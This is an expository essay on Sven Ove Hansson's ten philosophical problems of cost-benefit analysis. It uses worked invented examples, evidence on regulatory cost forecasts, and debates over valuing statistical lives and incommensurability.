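# Sven Ove Hansson on the philosophical problems of cost-benefit analysis

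## Cost-benefit analysis and Hansson's ten problems

Cost-benefit analysis is a family of methods for weighing the advantages and disadvantages of options in numbers, usually sums of money. An analyst adds up the good effects of each option, subtracts the bad ones and recommends the option with the largest surplus. Governments use it to decide whether to build a railway, tighten a limit on a pollutant or require a guard on a machine. British departments must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), a manual for appraising proposals, whenever significant public spending is involved. In the United States, presidential orders require agencies to estimate the benefits and costs of every economically significant rule. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews those rules, sets out the procedure in a short guide, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*.

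Sven Ove Hansson is a Swedish philosopher of risk who became professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2000. He came to the subject partly through practical work. Hansson's CV (2016) lists three years as a trade union official responsible for industrial medicine and toxicology, and two as head of the secretariat of a government committee that reformed Sweden's control of hazardous chemicals.

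Hansson's "Weighing Risks and Benefits" (2004) examines a discrepancy between policy areas. Risk analysts usually weigh everyone's total benefits against everyone's total risks, while the ethics of clinical trials requires a favourable balance for each person separately. Hansson suspects that these practices grew out of tradition and social relations, since he finds little explicit argument for them. His "Philosophical Problems in Cost-Benefit Analysis" (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2007) is broader, investigating ten classes of philosophical problems that affect how well the method as a whole works in practice.

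### How an analysis runs

The analyst starts with a list of options and a baseline, meaning a forecast of what will happen if nobody adopts any of the proposals. The American office asks agencies to compare their preferred rule with at least one stricter and one milder version, and to consider not regulating.

The analyst next identifies the effects of each option. Some are intended and obvious, such as fewer accidents. Others are side effects, good or bad. A fuel-economy standard for light trucks, for example, may cut emissions from refineries but also make the trucks less safe. Many of the effects that prompt governments to act, such as pollution, are externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. The total excludes payments that only move money from one group to another. If a government taxes a pollutant, the cost of the policy is what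 firms spend on cleaner production, not the tax itself, which passes from the firms to the treasury.

Few effects are certain, so the analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. The sum is the expected value. For an option with three possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and values v₁, v₂ and v₃, it is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃.

This step already involves a judgement about risk. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first amounts to 0.001 expected deaths and the second to 0.0005. Someone who counts all deaths equally and goes by expected value must therefore prefer the second risk, and cannot take special caution against large disasters.

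Then the analyst puts a price on each effect. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Analysts infer it from what people do in markets when they can. For something without a market, such as a remote wilderness that few will ever visit, they may ask people what they would pay to keep it, a technique called contingent valuation. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is a sum for preventing one expected death among people whom nobody can identify in advance. Analysts often derive it from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The American office calls the shortened name "value of life" misleading, because the figure applies to small changes in risk, not to any particular person's life.

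Analysts also discount benefits and costs that fall in different years to a common date, which gives later effects less weight. The American office asks for results at annual rates of 3 and 7 per cent. A benefit of $1 million thirty years from now counts as roughly $412,000 today at 3 per cent and $131,000 at 7 per cent.

Finally, the analyst subtracts each option's total discounted costs from its total discounted benefits, ranks the options, and tests how much the ranking depends on uncertain assumptions. In an accompanying description, the analyst covers effects that are hard to price and explains who gains and who loses.

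### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for factories. The rule and its numbers are invented. It would cost industry $50 million. It would lower the risk of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100,000 workers, which makes 10 expected deaths prevented, and it would avoid injuries worth $5 million. Write V for the value of a statistical life in millions of dollars. The rule's net benefit, in millions, is then

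10V + 5 − 50 = 10V − 45.

If a life is valued at $4 million, the rule's costs exceed its benefits by $5 million, but at $6 million its benefits exceed its costs by $15 million, even though the factories, machines and workers are the same. The result changes at $4.5 million, which British officials would call the switching value. When the American office wrote its guide, agencies were using values from roughly $5 million to $9 million, which would give the rule a surplus of $5 million to $45 million.

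Cost-benefit analysis recommends the option with the largest surplus of benefits over costs, so a rule whose benefits exceed its costs may still not be recommended. A milder rule, also hypothetical, would cost $20 million, prevent 6 expected deaths and avoid injuries worth $1 million.

| Net benefit, in millions of dollars | At $4 million per life | At $6 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | −5 | +15 |
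| Milder rule | +5 | +17 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 |

At $6 million per life, the strict rule still beats having no rule, but the milder one now beats both. The strict rule comes out first only above $6.5 million per life. An official who hadn't considered the milder rule would have recommended the strict one at $6 million without making any arithmetic errors.

### Applied consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* traces its appeal to the thought that the right choice is whatever makes the world best in the future, since nobody can change the past. Cost-benefit analysis has the same structure, since it adds up the effects of each option and selects the one with the best total.

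Hansson goes further and calls cost-benefit analysis the only well-developed form of applied consequentialism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes a conventional division of work in which moral philosophers judge actions whose outcomes are already settled, and decision theorists then add the probabilities. Neither group has to say which options to consider, how to find out what they will lead to, or how to weigh a case of asthma against an hour of lost work. A government agency has to do all of this, on a deadline and in public, and over the years economists and officials have written procedures for each part. Cost-benefit analysis therefore shows what a consequentialist has to do to reach an actual decision, and Hansson uses it as a testing ground for consequentialism. If the procedure fails for reasons that have little to do with money, consequentialists have a problem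 too, including those who would never put a price on anything.

Cost-benefit analysis fits less closely with utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory. The Oxford University Press textbook summary *Cost-benefit analysis* points out that utilitarians count well-being and suffering, or the satisfaction of preferences, while analysts count money. Both add up gains and losses across people. Analysts can also count things other than welfare. The same summary quotes Hansson's remark that an analysis can include moral duties, for instance by giving their violation a negative weight. A broken promise or an infringed right would then count in the total, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it, which many people who believe in duties would refuse to accept.

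Hansson also finds the method philosophically interesting because it depends on counterfactuals, claims about what would happen under conditions that may never come about. An analyst who compares three options is comparing three possible futures, at most one of which will happen. The baseline is also a possible future. Under British guidance, "business as usual" does not mean doing nothing, because people, firms and public bodies will go on pursuing their aims with the means they have. In the factory example, some employers would have replaced their old machines without the rule. Those replacements are part of the baseline, so the analyst may not credit the rule with the accidents they would have prevented.

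The figure of 10 deaths prevented is therefore a difference between two forecasts. If the government adopts the rule, inspectors can later count the workers who died, but they can only estimate how many would have died without it. A careful evaluation can improve that estimate by comparing similar factories that the rule does and does not cover, but the result is still an estimate. The UK government warns officials that if they overstate the costs and risks of carrying on as before, intervention will look better than it is, and that understating them has the opposite effect.

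### The ten problems

Hansson groups the ten problems by the three phases of an analysis. First, someone frames the decision. The analyst then characterizes the options by working out what each would lead to, and finally values those consequences.

Framing the decision:

1. Topic selection: which questions receive an analysis at all.
2. The decision perspective: how the answer depends on whose decision it is taken to be.
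3. Synopticism: the attempt to combine many decisions into one large calculation, with the danger of too much central control.

Characterizing the options:

4. Prediction: how much anyone can know about the effects.
5. Control over future decisions: whether to treat the decision-maker's own later choices as open or as something to forecast.
6. Moral exclusion: whether some consequences ought not to count.
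7. Biased delimitation: which effects drop out of the analysis, and in whose favour.

Valuing the consequences:

8. Incommensurability: the lack of a common measure for such things as a life and a sum of money.
9. Transferability across contexts: whether a value found in one setting holds in another.
10. Interpersonal compensability: whether one person's larger gain cancels another person's loss.

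Seven of the ten problems on this list arise before anyone has chosen the value of a life, the number that seemed to decide the result in the factory example. They concern whether the government studied factory safety or something else, whether it considered the milder rule, and how anyone arrived at the figure of 10 deaths. Discounting, which economists debate at length, is not listed as a separate problem.

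The problems also differ in how closely they are tied to the method. Hansson (2010) acknowledges in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, an entry for the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, that every way of evaluating future effects tends to neglect those that are hard to foresee. A parliamentary committee that used no numbers would have the same problem. But Hansson regards the last two items on his list, transferability and interpersonal compensability, as essential to cost-benefit analysis, so an analyst who gave them up would no longer be doing it.

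### What Hansson accepts

Hansson accepts that decision-makers should weigh advantages against disadvantages, but he disagrees with the analysts about how to do it. Other critics often object to putting a price on lives and to contingent valuation surveys. Hansson does not rest his case on either, because he considers neither essential to the method. An analyst could express the value of a life in some unit other than money, or estimate the value of a forest without a survey, and would still be weighing pros and cons numerically. If a particular survey produces absurd answers, another analyst can correct it, so Hansson concentrates on problems that would remain after such corrections.

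In 2007, Hansson nevertheless concludes that cost-benefit analysis malfunctions and may be flawed in its very construction. He still thinks that people can use it, with great caution, because he has no better alternative to recommend. This is a weak endorsement, since it would no longer hold if someone produced a better alternative. But it does mean that he doesn't take the ten problems as grounds for officials to stop calculating.

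Hansson's 2010 dictionary entry explains more clearly what caution means in practice. Several of the difficulties, he writes, become much less serious when officials treat an analysis as one of several inputs, and more serious when they present it as a final verdict that a rational decision-maker must obey. Official guidance already partly treats analysis as one input among several. The UK government tells its officials that a ranking by monetary value cannot settle a decision by itself, and that they must also consider unpriced effects, risks and the distribution of gains and losses, among other things. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs likewise warns that an estimate of net benefits may mislead when it omits important effects. Its general instruction, however, is still to choose the option with the highest net benefits, taking distribution and unpriced effects into account,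 unless a statute requires something else.

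## Which options and effects are counted when technology is regulated

Hansson's problem of topic selection is that governments analyse the rules that cut pollution but not the business decisions that cause it. A company that wants to open a chemical plant works out whether the plant will be profitable. It doesn't have to show that the plant's benefits exceed its costs for everyone, including the people downwind. If an American agency later proposes a limit on the plant's emissions, and the rule is economically significant, the agency does have to estimate the rule's costs and benefits to everyone.

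The timing of an analysis can also change its result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant costs $20 million to build and then earns a surplus of $30 million over its life, while its smoke does $12 million of damage. An analysis before construction would show a net loss of $2 million. But if an agency first does the analysis just after the plant opens, when deciding whether to close it, the $20 million has already been spent. Closing the plant would now give up $30 million to avoid $12 million of damage, so the agency leaves it open.

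The usual defence is that cost-benefit analysis stands in for a missing market. A company buys its steel and labour from people who are free to refuse, so its plans have already passed a market test of whether others value those things more. On this view, the company's plant needs no further analysis. Nobody can buy cleaner air for a whole town this way, so when a government decides how clean the air should be, an analyst has to estimate what a market would have shown about how much people value it.

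But the market tested only the parts of the plan that had a price. The smoke is an externality. There is no market for clean air, so the town can't buy it and the company's calculation omits the smoke. The argument for analysing the emission limit therefore applies equally to the plant. Hansson's complaint still holds, although it doesn't follow that officials should check every private investment, which would be expensive and require the kind of central oversight he also distrusts.

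### Whose decision, and how much of it

The next problem Hansson raises is that the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on whose decision the analyst takes it to be. One of his examples is a road project with two expected deaths among the construction workers. A ministry choosing between this road and no road counts the deaths as a cost, which the benefits of a busy road will easily outweigh. The contractor and the safety inspectors are choosing how to build the road, and better equipment or a slower schedule might prevent the same two deaths. If the ministry enters the deaths as a fixed cost, it has in effect settled a question about site safety without comparing any of the safety options.

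Another example is a European Union country that considers cutting its emissions alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the union has ten identical countries, and that a cut by any one of them costs that country 5 and brings each of the ten a benefit of 1. A country acting alone gets 1 − 5 = −4, so the cut fails a national analysis. Across the union, the same cut yields 10 − 5 = +5. If all ten act, each receives a benefit of 10 at a cost of 5. Whether the cut passes or fails depends on whether the analyst works for one government or for all of them, and cost-benefit analysis has no rule for choosing between the two.

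An obvious remedy is to widen the analysis to include every connected decision. Hansson mentions Sweden's separate agencies for different kinds of traffic. A road agency can plan the best possible road network and still give poor advice because it hasn't considered what the railways could carry. A joint analysis would correct this. Extending this reasoning leads to synopticism, in which a single calculation covers many decisions.

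Hansson has three main reasons for resisting a single risk calculation for all sectors. First, he argues in his 2010 dictionary entry that very large optimizations tend to fail for much the same reasons as centralized economic planning. Second, decisions about safety are bound up with other decisions in their own fields. Hansson (2000) points out in *Seven Myths of Risk* that traffic safety depends on town planning, workplace safety on labour law, and breast-cancer screening on how a country organizes preventive medicine. Ranking the risks from all these fields on one list loses those connections. Third, a single calculation would override the procedures by which each sector reaches decisions, which Hansson considers incompatible with democracy as we know it.

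These objections don't count against a joint study of roads and railways in one region. They become stronger as an analysis covers more, and the democratic objection applies mainly to results that bind elected politicians, much less to results that only inform them. A sensible scope therefore probably lies somewhere between one agency's budget and all of public policy, but officials have to find it case by case.

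### Forecasting what a technology will do

Once the scope is settled, the analyst has to predict effects. This may be fairly easy for a familiar machine, but it is much harder for a new technology. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2004) uses nanotechnology to explain why. Often nobody knows whether the devices under discussion are feasible. Even if they are, their effects depend on how people respond through markets, politics and social convention, and past experience is a poor guide when the technology is unlike anything before it.

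Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of uncertainty when they aren't. Hansson adds "great uncertainty", in which people may not know what the options or the possible outcomes are. An analyst then lacks both the list of outcomes and the probabilities needed to calculate an expected value.

Testing a technology before its introduction can reduce its harms but doesn't reveal all of them. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airbags. Before their mass introduction around 1990, engineers ran laboratory crashes with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and changed the design in response. Inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers substantially reduced these injuries only after studying real accidents. Forecasters in 1989 would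 have missed these injuries, and would later have overestimated them if they had assumed the early injuries would continue.

Effects also have further effects. A new road may bring a shopping centre, which may close shops in nearby villages, which may persuade young families to leave. Cost-benefit analysis has no rule for where an analyst should stop. Discounting gives less weight to effects in the distant future, but it doesn't help with a long chain of effects over the next five years. An analyst who keeps going can reach almost any conclusion, since, as Hansson notes, nearly every action could start a social conflict that ends in war.

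His response is to examine what he calls mere possibility arguments, which recommend or reject an action only because it *could* lead to something. Some of them are sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and holds it to his head as a joke, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. To sort the good arguments from the bad, Hansson proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Look for an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely.
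- **Alternative causes.** Ask whether the effect is just as plausible without the action. Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any other useful technology that received the money instead.

Hansson later built these tests into a five-step procedure. People first collect possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists then refute some of them or make them more specific. The third step is to apply the two tests. The fourth is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, giving more weight to effects that are novel, have no limit in space or time, or disturb complex systems. The fifth is "hypothetical retrospection", a search for a course of action that people could still defend when they looked back on it.

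The procedure partly addresses the stopping problem, since an analyst can drop effects that are equally likely under every option. But in the 2004 version, two effects count as equally plausible when nobody can tell which is more plausible. An inventive opponent could therefore neutralize a warning about a poorly understood technology by thinking of an equally obscure benefit. The procedure also produces a shorter list of concerns without probabilities, so its results can't be entered directly into a cost-benefit total.

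### Decisions that lead to other decisions

The effects of a decision include further decisions, possibly by the same people. Hansson's example is a hotel in a national park. One hotel may do little harm. But once the authorities have approved it, they will find it harder to refuse the next applicant, and the park may end up with a row of hotels.

Suppose the first hotel would bring a surplus of $4 million, and the hotels likely to follow would together cause a loss of $20 million. If p is the probability that the authorities approve the later hotels, the expected value of approving the first is 4 − 20p, in millions of dollars. This is negative if p exceeds 20 per cent. An official who says "we can always refuse the others" is assuming that p is zero. Another official, who has seen the same authority give way before, may set p at 50 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $6 million.

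Both have a point. The authority can refuse, and it seems odd for a decision-maker to treat its own future conduct as outside its control. But future members of the authority may have other views, and present members may know that they give in under pressure. Technology regulators have the same difficulty when they license a trial on the understanding that they can withdraw the licence later. How much control they will have by then is partly a question of fact, and the analyst must assume an answer before calculating anything.

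### Birch's case against the method in pandemics

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that uncertainty of this sort can make cost-benefit analysis the wrong tool. Birch (2024), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, points out that scientists advising the British government early in the COVID-19 pandemic modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and declined to give it a probability. With so little evidence, their personal degrees of belief would have reflected their own prior assumptions and values, and Birch sees no reason why such assumptions should set national policy.

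He also objects to the usual treatment of risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed four years of healthy life to a 50 per cent chance of ten years and a 50 per cent chance of none. A standard analysis favours the gamble because its expected value is higher, at five years. Birch finds either choice reasonable. Analysts can adjust their formulas for caution, but then somebody must decide whose caution counts and how much. Birch's third reason is that no common unit can properly weigh children's lost schooling against the lives that closing schools might save.

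Birch instead proposes that governments take proportionate precautions against any urgent and credible threat of grave harm. An assembly of 150 to 300 citizens, drawn from a standing pool of about 6,000 randomly chosen people, would question scientists and vote on whether such a threat exists. The same assembly or a second one would then judge possible responses. A proportionate response must be permissible in principle, adequate to the threat, reasonably necessary and consistent.

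A defender of cost-benefit analysis can reply that wide probability ranges are sometimes harmless. If closing a border is the better option whether the chance of a severe outbreak is 2 per cent or 40 per cent, nobody needs a more exact figure. Birch's first objection applies when the recommendation changes within the range, which is when ministers most need help. Although his assembly would know no more about the virus than the analysts do, it would vote openly on how much evidence is enough. In an ordinary analysis, that judgement may be hidden in the choice of a probability.

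### Effects that analysts leave out

Hansson's problem of moral exclusion is that analysts sometimes have reason to ignore an effect they could easily predict. For example, a government considering speed cameras has to decide whether to count the time that drivers now save by breaking the limit. Drivers value that time, so counting it makes the cameras look less worthwhile. Leaving it out may well be right, but doing so rests on a moral judgement that people have no claim to the gains from endangering others, and an analyst can't derive that judgement from the consequences alone.

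More often, analysts leave out effects because they cannot quantify them. Hansson's examples are cultural impoverishment, social isolation and growing tension between social groups. Leaving these out favours options with such drawbacks over options whose drawbacks are quantified. The costs of regulation to industry are usually quantified and look reliable, but Hansson cites evidence that forecasters often overestimate them.

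Some of that evidence comes from workplace safety. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reviewed six studies comparing the predicted and actual costs of safety rules. The office concluded that the rules had cost considerably less than the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had predicted, according to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). OSHA's analysts had concentrated on conventional equipment, which courts would accept as proof that firms could comply. Many firms then found newer and cheaper methods.

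In a 1997 article in The American Prospect, the economists Goodstein and Hodges collected a dozen environmental and workplace cases. The cost forecast was too high in every case, and at least double the actual cost in all but one. For cleaning up existing pollution, they found that forecasts were too low, as the last row here shows.

| Measure | Forecast cost | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coke-oven standard, 1976 | $200 million to over $1 billion | $160 million |
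| Vinyl chloride standard, 1974 | $109 million a year, for looser limits than OSHA adopted | About $20 million a year |
| Restoring strip mines, 1978 | $6 to $12 per ton of coal | $0.50 to $1 per ton in eastern mines |
| Sulphur dioxide permits | $750 per ton (government), $1,500 (industry) | About $100 per ton in 1997 |
| Sewage treatment, 1972 | $12.6 billion | Over $160 billion by 1981 |

Goodstein and Hodges attribute the low costs of prevention to innovation. Forecasters assumed that firms would add filters to their existing processes, but many firms changed the processes themselves. Harrington and colleagues ask why innovation doesn't also keep the costs of public works below forecasts, since these projects are notorious for overruns. They suggest that incentives play a part. Firms complain loudly if an agency underestimates the cost of a new rule, whereas an agency and its contractors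 share an interest in not publicizing the rising cost of a clean-up.

### What later reviews found

Later reviews also find that forecasts tend to overestimate costs, but less dramatically. Harrington and colleagues examined 25 rules and counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or within 25 per cent of it. Regulators had overestimated total costs for 12 rules and underestimated them for 6. Harrington and colleagues left out forecasts by industry, which has a motive to exaggerate, and criticized Goodstein and Hodges for including them and for sometimes comparing one forecast with a later forecast.

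Harrington and colleagues also found that total costs were often lower than forecast because a rule had achieved less than planned. There might have been less pollution to remove than regulators thought, or fewer firms might have complied than expected. In such cases the forecast overstated the benefits as well. They found that federal environmental and workplace regulators underestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it.

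Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Six of eight federal cost forecasts were too high, but five of those six concerned efficiency standards for household appliances. One of the two low forecasts, for a rule requiring renewable fuel, suggests that analysts can overestimate innovation as well as underestimate it. The price of the credits that fuel suppliers needed rose to as much as 1,400 per cent above the government's cost estimate, partly because advanced biofuels took longer to develop than officials had assumed.

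The most recent and most cautious of these reviews, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 28 studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Firms had complied in ways that the agency didn't expect for 10 of the 13 rules, but only a few studies provided any evidence on a rule's total cost. Fraas and colleagues call the earlier findings of overestimation "largely suggestive". Even the sulphur dioxide case looks weaker now, because the few estimates of that programme's total cost are not very different from the agency's forecast, despite the collapse in permit prices. A permit price indicates the cost of removing one more ton, which can fall much further than the total cost. Simpson (2014), in *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?*, likewise notes that most studies point to overestimation but that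 results from such different industries are hard to combine.

Hansson is probably right that estimates of compliance costs tend to be too high, but "generally above 100 per cent" should not be used as a correction factor. Whether the error biases the analysis against regulation also depends on how accurately the benefits were estimated. In the invented factory-safety rule, with a life valued at $4 million, costs exceeded benefits by $5 million. If firms find a way to comply for $25 million instead of $50 million, the rule has a surplus of 40 + 5 − 25 = $20 million. That is more than the surplus of the milder rule, which would be $15 million if its cost halved too.

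Now suppose the cost is $25 million because the rule reached only half the workers. The rule then prevents 5 deaths, valued at $20 million, and avoids $2.5 million in injuries, which leaves a net loss of $2.5 million. Someone who checked only the compliance costs would find the same error in both cases.

### Deciding what to include

An analyst who wants to avoid biased omissions needs a criterion for which effects to include. Including every effect is impossible. Including every effect large enough to matter is better, but the analyst may not know how large an effect is until after assessing it. In practice, the criterion tends to become including every important effect that someone can assess with reasonable effort. This is workable, but it leaves out important effects that are too hard to assess.

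Closing a rural railway line might save $3 million a year, which is easy to calculate, but isolate 2,000 people who depend on the trains. The criterion excludes this isolation because it is hard to calculate, even if it is the largest effect. The analyst can still work out how large the harm must be to outweigh the saving. Divided among 2,000 people, the saving is $1,500 each, so closure is worthwhile only if the harm to an average passenger is less than that each year. Politicians can sensibly debate that figure without a precise estimate of what isolation costs.

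Hansson discusses two broader replies that defenders of cost-benefit analysis make to the charge of omission. The first is that analysts could and should include everything, for instance by putting a price on inequality and adding it to the total. Hansson answers that people appeal to such all-embracing analyses far more often than they carry them out. The second reply, which official guidance already partly adopts, is that an analysis is only one of several inputs to a decision.

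The second reply is more realistic, but it puts a burden on readers of the reports. A single dollar figure is easier to quote than three pages on social isolation, and it may dominate the discussion even when everyone agrees that it is incomplete. A government also cannot freely mix the two replies. If an analyst has already priced inequality into the total, a minister who then marks the proposal down for inequality counts it twice.

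The philosopher David Schmidtz accepts that a proposal that passes a cost-benefit analysis may need further debate, but thinks one that fails needs none. Hansson objects that the analysis may leave out considerations in favour of a proposal that fails. Keeping the railway open, for example, fails by $3 million a year on the effects that the analyst could measure, so under Schmidtz's rule the discussion would end without considering the passengers.

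## Putting a monetary value on lives

Analysts once left out deaths, along with other effects they could not quantify. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a think tank started with Air Force money, to design a first strike. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage within a fixed budget. In 1950 they recommended overwhelming the Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys. Their calculation gave no weight to the aircrews' lives. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes how this infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots and who also wanted newer jets.

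Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, argued in an internal memo that planners had to compare lives with dollars, "cold-blooded as it may sound". If the Air Force would give up $15,000 of equipment to save a man whose replacement costs $10,000 to train, it values him at $15,000 or more. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, used this approach in a 1963 dissertation to calculate that the Air Force's spending on an ejection capsule for one bomber implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life. This calculation measured what commanders would pay, not how the crews themselves weighed money against danger.

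In a 1968 essay, Carlson's supervisor, Thomas Schelling, proposed valuing a small reduction in the risk of death by what it is worth to the people who face that risk. Until then, economists had mostly valued a life by the person's earnings. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that this method left out everyone outside the labour force and ignored how much people wanted to avoid dying.

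Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for $400 more in pay. The value of a statistical life is then

$400 ÷ (1/10,000) = $4 million.

Among 10,000 such workers, one extra death is expected, and together they receive $4 million for the risk. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for $4 million. Banzhaf notes that economists can measure the value of a reduction in risk, while a government that saves lives seems to need to know the value of a life. Schelling's concept is somewhere between the two.

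The economist W. Kip Viscusi brought the concept into American regulation. According to Marketplace (2019), he came in to settle a dispute between OSHA, which wanted employers to label dangerous chemicals, and the Office of Management and Budget, which thought the rule wasn't worth its cost.

### What American agencies use now

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The version of DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) in effect since March 2026 lists $9.1 million for 2012. The method has not changed, so the increase comes from inflation and rising real incomes. At $14.2 million, the strict factory rule in the earlier example would have a surplus of $97 million. The Daily Beast gives the Environmental Protection Agency's figure as roughly $11.7 million.

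In January 2026, however, the EPA stopped applying any such figure to the two air pollutants that matter most in its analyses, fine particles and ozone. In its analysis of emission limits for new gas turbines, EPA (2026) explains that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It criticizes using a national average benefit per ton of pollution, which ignores differences in weather and in how many people live nearby, and it considers the health effects of low concentrations especially uncertain. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) says the halt will last while the agency considers other techniques. The EPA set no date for resuming, and said only that it would do so once it was confident enough in the modelling.

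The turbine analysis is an example. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the EPA estimated that the rule would save industry between $34 million and $87 million by 2032. It gave the effect on nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, only in tons, as an increase of 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and a reduction of 15 to 296 tons by 2032. Readers can't tell from this whether the rule would prevent more deaths than it causes. In the factory example, where the net benefit was 10V − 45, this is equivalent to removing the term 10V without changing the value of V.

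ABC News (2026) reported that the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But readers can no longer tell from the total how much those lives counted. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that avoided deaths from these two pollutants have provided most of the benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. Hubbell has a stake in the old method, having led the team that built the EPA's software for such estimates, but he and Krupnick show that the agency had long published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central figures, and that it still states compliance costs in dollars although they are uncertain too.

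The EPA's doubts about national averages are reasonable, but they justify publishing a wider range. Anyone who reads only the total will count a blank as zero, and Viscusi told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". The sums can be very large. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will forgo about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

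### Are lives and money comparable at all?

Many critics would object to the $14.2 million as strongly as to the zero. They hold that lives and money cannot be measured on a common scale, so any figure is arbitrary, and that putting a price on human life degrades it.

Hansson replies that the figure is the amount society tends to pay, or ought to pay, to save a life. He says it isn't a price, because there is no market in lives and nobody who pays the sum acquires another person or the right to kill one. He adds that most of the difficulty would remain if money were left out. Governments would still have to decide how many cases of juvenile diabetes are as bad as one death, or how much human suffering would justify letting an antelope species die out. The EPA's turbine rule supports his point, since officials who declined to put a monetary value on the health effects still had to choose a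 limit.

Still, because people use money to buy and sell, they may take a dollar figure to mean that a life can be exchanged for something else. They would not take a scale of healthy years this way, even if it ranked every option in the same order.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways. They use commodities but owe one another respect, and measuring the value of both by willingness to pay treats people as commodities too. She also doubts that wages reveal what workers think their lives are worth, because someone who takes a dangerous job may be trying to support a family. Mark Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. Someone might happily visit a ski resort in a wilderness and still vote against building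 it. Willingness to pay measures that person's wish to ski but not their view of what the country should protect.

Hansson's reply doesn't fully answer either of them. It shows that governments must compare deaths with other things, but not that they should do so by looking at what people pay as workers or shoppers. Sagoff's citizens, though, would still have to decide how much to spend on safety, and a vote against the ski resort doesn't settle that.

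The economist Jonathan Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, distinguishes two ideas that critics often confuse. Two options are incomparable if nobody can rank them, and incommensurable if no common scale measures the difference between them precisely. Hansson's argument that society has to compare lives with other goods therefore leaves open whether money can measure the difference.

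Aldred gives a formula in which it can't. With numbers invented here, suppose a woman's well-being is

v = 100 − 1000/(10 + Y),

where Y is her income in thousands of dollars. At an income of $40,000 her well-being is 80. More money always helps her, but no amount will take her above 100. If the destruction of a forest lowers her well-being by 25, no sum can make up for it, although the loss is finite. A new local hospital might, if it were worth 30 to her, and ordinary people can't buy themselves a hospital. Aldred quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that the measuring rod of money "is not long enough to encompass life and death".

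Even smaller losses may lack a single price. Aldred imagines someone who would rather keep a small wood than have a road. She might find the road plus £300 roughly as good as the wood, and the road plus £900 roughly as good too, although she would prefer £900 to £300. If 10,000 people feel as she does, the wood is worth anything from £3 million to £9 million, so an analysis of a road with a £5 million surplus has no definite result.

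Defenders answer that policies involve small risks, and that almost everyone accepts small risks for money. Aldred replies that the argument can also be run in reverse. If no sum would compensate someone for certain death, one could conclude, by equally small steps, that no sum would compensate for a tiny risk of it. That conclusion is hard to believe, since people cross roads to save a minute. But Aldred needs only the weaker point that the rate at which people trade money for small risks may not apply to large ones. The value of a statistical life is easiest to defend where each person's risk changes only slightly, as it does under most pollution rules.

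The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later headed the White House office that reviews regulations, defends putting a monetary value on lives in *Your Money or Your Life*. The article, published in The New Republic, reviews a book by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who are critics of the practice. Nobody proposes to remove all carbon monoxide from the air, because that would mean giving up the petrol engine. Wherever regulators stop, they imply a limit on what they will spend to prevent a death, and Sunstein thinks they should state that limit openly. He imagines an arsenic standard that costs $900 million a year and prevents five deaths, which comes to $180 million per death. An official who refuses to calculate this figure will still have to accept or reject the standard. Sunstein adds that pricing lives can lead to more regulation, and credits cost-benefit studies with helping to remove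 lead from petrol.

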